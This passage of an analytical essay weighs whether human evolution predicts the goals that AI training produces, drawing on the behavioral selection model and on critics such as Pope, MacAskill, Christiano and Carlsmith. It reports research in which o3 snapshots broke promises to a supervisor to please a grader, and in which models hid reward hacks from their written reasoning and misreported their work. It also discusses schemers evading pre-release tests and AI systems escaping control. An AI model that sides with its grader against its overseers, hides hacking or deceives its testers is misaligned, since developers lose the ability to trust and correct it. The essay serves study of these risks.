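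One partial remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers reword the training instructions to permit the exploit. The model still learns to cheat, but it misbehaves less elsewhere. So the goal a model learns depends partly on whether its behaviour was permitted, not only on whether it was rewarded. Højmark and colleagues caution that undesirable generalization can still occur. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that trying to change a model's beliefs about cheating by training it on invented documents did not provide the same protection.

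### Testing whether a model is after the reward

The CoinRun agent pursued a proxy for reward, as people pursue proxies for fitness. A system that pursued the reward itself would be more like a person who consciously tried to maximise their fitness.

Another of Shah and colleagues' agents had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, it followed a partner that knew the order. When the researchers paired it with a partner that got the order wrong, it kept following and repeatedly lost points, even though it could observe its past rewards.

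A language model's training data includes descriptions of how developers train and grade such models, so it could in principle learn the goal of getting a good grade. It is hard to tell from a model's behaviour whether it has this goal, because it would act the same as a model with the intended goal whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend.

The reasoning that models write out before answering is an unreliable guide to their goals. Google's full safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), describes a small training run in which pressure on this reasoning made the model mention hacking less. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures showing that hacking-related words became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

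Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what models believed about the grader and watched whether their behaviour changed too. For each test they generated thousands of fictional articles, memos and papers. In one set, the grader preferred one style of code and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite style. A second set reversed the two preferences. They trained one copy of the model on each set and gave both copies the same coding tasks. Their measure was

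gap = share of answers in a style when the grader prefers it − share when the other authority prefers it

A large positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on three models they had trained to please a known authority. The method usually identified the right authority. For the model trained to please graders, the gap was 81 percentage points in one test against users. The method did worse on the model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks.

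They then tested four snapshots of o3, an older OpenAI model, taken during reinforcement learning that focused on its abilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's preference influenced the model more as training went on. The other authorities' influence relative to one another changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more obedient to whichever authority it read about.

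In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Snapshot of o3 | When it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | When it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

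In both cases the model had also learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late snapshot looked honest when it had learned that honesty earned reward, and mostly broke its promise when it had learned otherwise. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

The result comes from a single training run, and the tendency to side with the grader grew less clearly in some coding tasks than in others. Released models also receive safety training, which these snapshots lacked. But gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI has released, already sided with the grader by 33 points on average in one set of tasks, and a version trained to hack rewards did so by 86 points. The same kind of training raised Kimi K2.5's figure only from 2 points to 15.

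Other evidence suggests that concern for the grader explains only part of what current models do. A comment on the research summary *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates* quotes Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic found internal signs that the model was aware of a grader without mentioning it. Suppressing these signs lowered the model's training reward but changed its behaviour mainly in superficial ways, such as reducing stylistic habits that graders encourage. The signs were also weaker in ordinary use than in training.

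*Why do models task game* finds that models that misreport their work often show no plan to deceive anyone and just start summarising what they have done. Across many models, those that cheat more also tend to invent plausible answers to impossible questions, such as ones about software that doesn't exist. This looks more like a general habit of producing whatever seems acceptable than like pursuit of a score.

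### Drives, reward or selection

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris set out a general way to predict which motives training will favour. They treat a motive as something inside the system that can gain or lose influence over its behaviour. It gains influence to the extent that the actions it leads to cause training to strengthen it, much as a gene spreads when its effects on its carriers lead to more copies of it.

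Several very different motives can do equally well by this standard. The human counterparts in the table are only rough.

| Motive | What the system pursues | Human counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| A patchwork of drives | Many things that each earned reward in some situations | Someone who wants food, sex, status and children to love |
| Reward-seeking | A high score | Someone who tries to maximise their inclusive fitness |
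| Influence-seeking | Its own selection, meaning continued influence over what the AI does | Someone who wants their own gene variants to become more common |
| Scheming | A distant goal that being selected would help it reach | A king who wants sons only so that they will defend his kingdom |

Reward-seeking and influence-seeking can diverge, as an organism's inclusive fitness and the success of its genes can. Suppose developers test a model by credibly offering it a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker accepts, even if it knows that the developers will then try to train this tendency away, while an influence-seeker declines because accepting would reduce its later influence. Højmark and colleagues did not test for this difference. Their method also can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some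 other goal.

Mallen and Shlegeris do not say which motive is most likely. Acting on drives is faster, because applying a simple rule in each situation takes less reasoning than working out what would earn reward. If developers use only a few kinds of reward, a few drives may cover them all. Drives can also apply only in some situations. Mallen and Shlegeris mention a model from Anthropic's research that pursued reward hacking when it wrote code but behaved well in conversation.

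Training is more likely to produce the general motives when it keeps presenting new kinds of task. No existing drive fits a new task, but a model that works out what would score well and acts on it gets reinforced. Scheming is favoured because many long-term goals would lead to it. But it requires more reasoning, and a schemer that misjudges its situation may reveal itself and lose its influence.

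If the reward is flawed, a model with the motive its developers intended won't earn the most reward, because disobeying instructions sometimes earns more. Training could still produce that motive, because it never pushes a model to the highest possible score, and what the model learned earlier from human writing continues to shape its behaviour. Developers also test models before releasing them, which works against plain reward-seekers but may favour a schemer they fail to detect.

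Samuelson and Swinkels argue that people have drives instead of a wish for fitness because our ancestors understood so little about reproduction. Langosco and colleagues cite a similar finding by Singh and colleagues, that artificial agents with limited experience or computing power often get more of the true reward if they pursue a proxy. The agents in CoinRun and the mazes had these limits, but a late snapshot of o3 can represent a grader and estimate what the grader will reward. The main advantage of drives should therefore shrink as models improve. The trend in o3 is consistent with this, although a single training run can't establish the cause.

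Inclusive fitness sharpens the contrast between humans and AI models because our ancestors could hardly have worked out what increased it, while a coding model can often work out what will be rewarded just by guessing which tests its program must pass. The fact that humans don't desire fitness is therefore weak evidence that language models won't seek reward.

The evolution argument's second premise, applied to AI, suggests that trained systems won't have what training rewards as their goal. The o3 results suggest that some acquire a goal close to it, which would make the argument wrong on this point. Its conclusion still wouldn't be reassuring, because developers want the job done and use reward only to measure that. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a reward-seeker has no reason to do what its developers intend when there is no grader, or when the grader can be fooled.

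Neither account covers what happens when a system thinks about its own motives. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) acknowledges that the model omits reflection and deliberation. Soares claims that people who understood fitness still declined to pursue it. His claim is about this kind of reflection, and the experiments on promises and coding style don't test it.

An unintended motive need not be disastrous, either. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) compares some such motives to hunger. Selection gave people a strong desire for food, which is not an "aligned" motive but is now fairly easy to satisfy. An AI system becomes dangerous if escaping its developers' control is the best way to satisfy its preferences, so developers could satisfy those preferences themselves when that is easy to do. This might work for a model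 whose preference for a high score is satisfied once it gets one, but not for a model whose preference has no limit.

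## Arguments for and against comparing evolution with AI training

Experiments can show which goals today's training produces, but nobody can yet experiment on a system far more capable than its makers. People who make the evolution argument use humans as evidence instead, because humans are the only species that became clever enough to remake the conditions in which it evolved. The argument works only if natural selection resembles AI training in the ways that determine which goals result.

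Evolution and AI training differ at nearly every step, so critics have proposed closer comparisons, mainly animal breeding and the learning a person does in one lifetime.

| | Natural selection | Animal breeding | Learning in one human life | Training a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Gene frequencies | Gene frequencies | Connections in a brain | Weights of a network |
| How often feedback comes | Once a generation | Once a generation | Almost constantly | After each batch of examples |
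| Who chooses the conditions | Nobody | The breeder | Partly parents and teachers | The developers |
| What sets the standard of success | Reproduction | The breeder's wishes | Inborn pleasures and pains | Scores the developers choose |
| Can the learner understand that standard? | Not for most of history | No | Often | Increasingly |

### Genes supply the rewards, not the values

Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that natural selection adjusts genomes and never directly adjusts what a person learns to value. A genome builds a brain with reward circuits, such as those for pleasure at sweet tastes and pain at injury, and the brain then learns from these rewards for decades. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes (2025) likewise matches the genome to the code that developers write, a lifetime of learning to training, and an adult to a trained system.

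If critics such as Pope are right, the usual examples from evolution don't show goal misgeneralization. In CoinRun, researchers moved the coin without retraining the agent. People alive today, however, grew up with ice cream rather than encountering it after growing up on the savanna. Pope calls ancestral and modern humans separate "training runs". On this view, the difference in their behaviour is between two systems trained on different data.

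Evolution's failure therefore also looks more like goal misspecification, in which the reward itself is wrong. Pope points out that the brain's reward circuitry contains no reference to inclusive genetic fitness. People may have learned quite well what their reward circuits reinforced. The corresponding danger for AI is that developers reward the wrong thing.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, was not reassured by this. He replied that if modern humans are a new training run, then a system's goals depend heavily on the details of its data and training conditions, which developers change with every new model. Pope answered that he couldn't see what else a system's goals would depend on. Mowshowitz's worry about AI training is reasonable, but human evolution adds no support for it.

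The training runs are also less separate than Pope suggests. Women who were already thirty when the pill came on sale had formed most of their desires without it, and many of them used it. They were much more like an agent that meets a new level after training. But people never stop learning, so even these women weren't "deployed" with fixed goals as the CoinRun agent was. An AI system that kept learning after its release would be more like these women than like the CoinRun agent.

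### Why human abilities grew so fast

Pope mainly argues against Soares's "sharp left turn", a scenario in which abilities carry over to new domains but good behaviour doesn't. He thinks this happened to humans because brains learn much faster than genes change, yet in most animals nearly all of that learning is lost at death. If a brain makes two small updates a second and a generation lasts twenty years, each person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for each step of natural selection. Pope estimates that once humans could pass on even a ten-thousandth of this learning through culture, culture advanced about 100,000 times faster than genes.

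AI training does not waste learning on a comparable scale. Some training methods do place one learning process inside another, but the one Pope cites used only 10 to 40 times more computation in the inner process than in the outer one, and later work got similar results after removing almost all of the inner process. To repeat what happened to humans, he writes, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose rewards don't refer to human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process, and let it run without supervision. He compares evolution to a carmaker whose cars explode because it used landmines as hubcaps, which is no evidence about the safety of other carmakers' cars.

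Mowshowitz asked why the ratio has to be in the billions, since an inner process might escape the outer one's control merely by being better at the relevant tasks. He also thought that if the landmine company had built the best cars in the world, its hubcaps would be some evidence of how far to trust carmakers.

Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, disputes this history. Besides genes, animals pass things on through teaching, imitation, and changes to their surroundings, such as beaver dams. In monkeys, about a tenth of the neurons in two regions of the cortex respond both when the animal acts and when it sees another do the same thing. Kulveit finds it odd that evolution did not expand these abilities sooner if passing on more learning was so valuable. He suggests that the turning point was the start of cultural evolution, a second search process that found things like fire and symbolic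 language. He thinks a similar jump in AI can't be ruled out, because nobody knows which account is right.

A commenter replied that beaver dams and imitation transmit far less than speech and don't convey why a technique works. That seems right, but it isn't enough to support Pope's conclusion. He needs to show that the cause of the jump in human capabilities is absent from AI, and he can't do that while the cause is in dispute.

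Byrnes adds that humans became powerful partly by transmitting ideas and partly by judging which ideas make sense and building on the good ones. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new data. Byrnes expects future AI systems to do this in every field. They would then create options for themselves that nobody had in mind during training, as humans did.

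### How much one case can prove

Pope and Mowshowitz also disagree about whether the human case is evidence at all. Their disagreement is easier to follow with Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of an observation on the odds of a hypothesis:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the observation if the hypothesis is true) / (chance of it if the hypothesis is false)

The fact that humans don't want fitness is evidence that training processes in general tend to produce agents that don't want what the process rewards. How strong this evidence is depends on how likely humans would be not to want fitness if there were no general tendency. Suppose someone starts out 50% confident that the tendency is general, and thinks that if it is, there is a 99% chance that humans wouldn't want fitness. If that chance would otherwise be only 20%, the observation raises their confidence to 83%. But if evolution's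 peculiarities would have made the chance 95% anyway, their confidence rises only to 51%.

Pope applies this reasoning to the sharp left turn. He thinks the human jump was almost certain whether or not there is a general tendency, so it isn't evidence for one. Mowshowitz replied that if civilisation had taken millions of years to develop and people consciously pursued their genetic fitness, everyone would find that reassuring, so the actual outcome must be some evidence the other way. He is right, but that evidence may be very weak. With the last set of numbers, finding that humans do want fitness would lower the probability of the hypothesis from 50% to 17%, while finding that they don't raises it by one percentage point.

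The definition of fitness affects this calculation slightly. A wish for inclusive fitness was even less likely to evolve than a wish for children, so its absence is weaker evidence of a general tendency. This does not affect the weak claim, which needs only one example.

### Developers can test and correct

In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope observes that evolution could not select against a liking for ice cream before ice cream existed. But AI developers can penalise an unwanted behaviour as soon as they think of it or see it.

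The philosopher William MacAskill made a broader version of this point in his 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argued that evolution had no aim of producing creatures that would keep maximising inclusive genetic fitness in unfamiliar environments, whereas developers will be trying to do the equivalent with AI. Developers can observe an AI system in a very wide range of situations, including ones designed to provoke bad behaviour, and can shape an individual mind during training and look inside it, at least partially. They can also train against a general desire to replicate or gain power, which natural selection often rewarded.

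The CoinRun experiments support MacAskill, since moving the coin in a few training levels largely corrected the agent's behavior. Humans in the Pleistocene had no contraceptive pills, so natural selection could not correct their response to contraception in the same way.

Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, replied that MacAskill had attacked an argument the book doesn't make. Gillen thinks the book uses evolution only to show that the link between training and the resulting preferences is complicated. On his reading, its pessimism comes from further premises: that some complications are hard to spot or patch, and that some appear only after an AI system has reflected on its goals or built new AI systems. Testing during development would not obviously find these complications. A commenter objected that the book distinguishes a single training run from the whole development process less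 carefully than Gillen does, and that few readers would have understood it his way.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI also says that the case does not rest on evolution, and he restates it without mentioning evolution in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argues that training for success tends to produce minds with many internal drives that happen to balance out in the training conditions. He says that current AI systems show signs of such drives, and that developers' fixes suppress the symptoms without fixing the causes. His example is restrictions that fail when the user switches to Portuguese.

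If Bensinger is right, the differences MacAskill lists can't refute the book's conclusion. But they still weaken the evolution argument, because a case that rests on how current AI systems behave must be judged on that behaviour. Evolution then serves as an illustration, much as Hubinger and colleagues presented it in 2019.

### Breeding as the better comparison

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of language models on human feedback, thinks animal breeding is a better analogy than evolution because breeders deliberately choose what to select for. He wrote in 2022 that if people had bred humans for friendliness and a willingness to accept correction, those humans would probably have been friendly and correctable across the present range of human behaviour. He thought that if the smartest of the friendly humans ran the breeding programme carefully, it might break down only far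 beyond current human abilities.

A later LessWrong post develops the idea using dog breeding. Breeders selected dogs for good behaviour in the homes and fields where they lived, not for fitness in every possible environment, and most breeds rarely attack people unprovoked. The post argues that asking whether humans maximise inclusive fitness is therefore like asking whether a language model would seize control of its own reward signal, and that it is more useful to ask whether the selected behaviour persists in the situations the breeder cares about.

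The post also describes advantages of training over breeding. A breeder has to wait for a useful mutation, while gradient descent adjusts every weight in a direction that improves the score. However, the post says that a superintelligent dog might not be safe, because it might replace its owners with improved ones who loved it more and played with it all day.

One reply is that dogs never acquire power over their breeders. Humans went from having few options to being able to redesign their surroundings, and a very capable AI system would go through a similar change. Developers can't realistically test how a system would behave after that change. They could increase its power gradually, but Bensinger compares this to giving a general one new soldier a day. A general who can't yet stage a coup may behave well for reasons that won't apply when he can. Developers could also try to convince a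 system that it already had the power to take over, but a clever one might not believe them.

The reply is right about the gap in the breeding comparison, but natural selection still isn't a good guide to the chance of disaster, because the humans who gained that power had never been bred for docility. Neither comparison includes both a careful breeder and a creature that becomes more powerful than the breeder.

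A MIRI staff member raised another difficulty, which is that selection can change traits nobody is checking. Tigers can be bright orange without alerting deer and similar prey, which see orange poorly against green. Breeders who wanted flat-faced bulldogs also got dogs that struggle to breathe. AI systems might vary in many more ways than dogs do, and developers might test for only some of those differences. A critic in the same discussion answered that neural networks tend to learn fairly simple patterns that fit their data, and that developers can supply billions of examples. Training has produced models that write fluent English, whereas nobody could breed a dog to speak it. On this view, the danger is that developers choose the wrong examples, and a simple pattern can still be the wrong one, as when an agent in CoinRun learned to go right instead of getting the coin.

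### A concept that came too late

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has written a series of essays on the alignment problem, argues that directing human motives at inclusive genetic fitness "wasn't even an option for natural selection", because people had no such concept until recently. This is one of his main objections to comparing evolution with AI training. Language models, by contrast, learn what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean from human writing before developers do much to shape their behaviour, so later training can use those concepts.

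Carlsmith's objection is considerably stronger when evolution's objective is correctly stated as inclusive fitness rather than number of offspring. Hamilton defined inclusive fitness in 1964, far too late for selection to make use of the concept. People have understood what it means to have many descendants for much longer. In Genesis, God promises Abraham descendants as numerous as the stars. If evolution's objective were simply offspring, selection would have had a usable concept for at least several thousand years, and probably far longer, and it would be harder to explain why most people did not come to want offspring above all else.

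Carlsmith acknowledges that understanding a goal doesn't guarantee wanting it. Soares gives the example of people who learned what fitness was and kept their old desires. But those people learned about fitness as adults, when their drives were already in place, whereas a model can learn about honesty before it is rewarded for honest behaviour. The tests on o3 suggest that such a model might still learn to please the grader instead of being honest, since it can represent the grader as well as honesty.

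Carlsmith still expects AI motives to be strange in some ways. He doubts that this guarantees disaster, because he thinks developers need a system that follows instructions and refuses to seize power, not one whose long-term goals they would trust without limit. An image classifier can be reliable enough to use even if it makes odd mistakes that no person would make, and he thinks the same may be true of an AI that follows instructions. But he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on this with systems smarter than humans.

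### A designer who went away

Byrnes accepts much of Pope's criticism but tries to keep what is useful in the human case. He replaces evolution with an imaginary designer called Ev, who represents a team of AI developers. Ev works 100,000 years ago and wants people to have high inclusive fitness. She gives them inborn drives and a brain that learns, adjusts the design until it works well in Africa, and then leaves them alone until 2025.

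Byrnes notes that fitness is relative, so Ev can't raise everyone's at once. Ev instead wants each person to do roughly as well as they can, given how everyone else behaves. This is close to the standard that inclusive fitness theory supports, and it avoids claiming that evolution maximised some quantity for the whole species.

People now take drugs to suppress the hunger they evolved to feel and hormones to prevent pregnancy. Curiosity evolved because it led people to explore their surroundings, but it now keeps them indoors exploring video games. Other species' evolved traits have also stopped working as they once did, but mostly because the climate changed or a new predator arrived. People changed their own conditions and are still changing them.

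Byrnes's main point is that Ev, the imagined designer in his version of the argument, would be surprised by how humans turned out, and that AI developers might be surprised in the same way. He considers it empty to ask whether she would be pleased that there are billions of people or disappointed by their small families, because many different aims could have led her to the same design. For example, she might have cared about DNA itself, or about any molecule that does the same job. His version therefore avoids most of the dispute about how to define evolution's objective, but it provides no measure of how bad the surprise would be.

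The best objection to the story is that Ev was absent, while developers can supervise a system as it works, inspect it and shut it down. Byrnes agrees that this matters a great deal. He remains mostly pessimistic because he expects developers to build systems that work out new ideas on their own, faster than people can follow. So how well the comparison holds depends largely on how closely developers will supervise such systems, which we can't learn from human prehistory.

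### Successful brains and feral machines

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller treats animal brains as a case of alignment, in which genes have to produce nervous systems whose behavior spreads those genes. Genes can't respond to a charging predator, so they have to help build a brain in advance that will. By the performance test, this has usually worked, and Kulveit likewise says that evolution kept brains mostly aligned in every species except humans.

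Evolution's record of producing animals whose behavior promotes their fitness looks much better by inclusive fitness than by personal fitness, which would count every sterile ant as a failure. But this record is limited evidence about very capable AI systems, because humans, the only species that has had the chance to redesign its world, are the exception to it.

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich ask whether AI systems might themselves evolve by natural selection. They are responding to the researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argued that competition among developers would favour selfish AI systems. Developers copy and modify successful models and abandon others, which meets a minimal definition of natural selection. Boudry and Friederich reply that selection becomes less Darwinian the more that intelligent people direct it. They compare AI development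 to domestication, in which a breeder can select for obedience. They would worry about AI systems that went feral, copying themselves and competing without human control.

Copies of one model have identical weights, so in a population of competing feral systems their relatedness could be close to 1. Under Hamilton's rule, selection would then favour a copy that shut itself down to help another whenever the other's gain in reproduction exceeded its own loss. Someone who looked only at each copy's own survival would badly underestimate how well such systems might cooperate with each other, perhaps against people.

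### Objections that depend on the definition of fitness

Some objections to the comparison gain or lose force with the definition of evolution's objective, and others don't change at all.

| Objection to the evolution argument | Effect of using inclusive fitness |
|---|---|
| Human numbers show that evolution succeeded (Cannell) | Fails, because unrelated strangers don't count |
| Evolution aligned nearly all animal brains | Stronger, because sterile workers count as successes |
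| People lacked the concept of the objective (Carlsmith) | Stronger, because the concept dates only from 1964 |
| Evolution set rewards and did not shape learned values directly (Pope) | Almost none |
| Developers can test and correct (MacAskill) | None |
| Breeding is the better comparison (Christiano) | None |

Whether sucralose is an example of goal misgeneralization depends on which goal we attribute to evolution. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* objects that the sweetener brings people closer to evolution's goal. That may be true if the goal was fitness, by either definition, but not if it was to take in calories. Sotala's objection about changing traits likewise counts only against a fixed target such as "eat sugar".

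The objections that don't depend on how fitness is defined weaken the strong claim most, because they concern what developers can do and evolution couldn't. Even if new records proved that childless people contribute nothing to their relatives' reproduction, so that modern humans do as badly by inclusive fitness as their birth rates suggest, MacAskill could still point out that nobody was trying to prevent that outcome.
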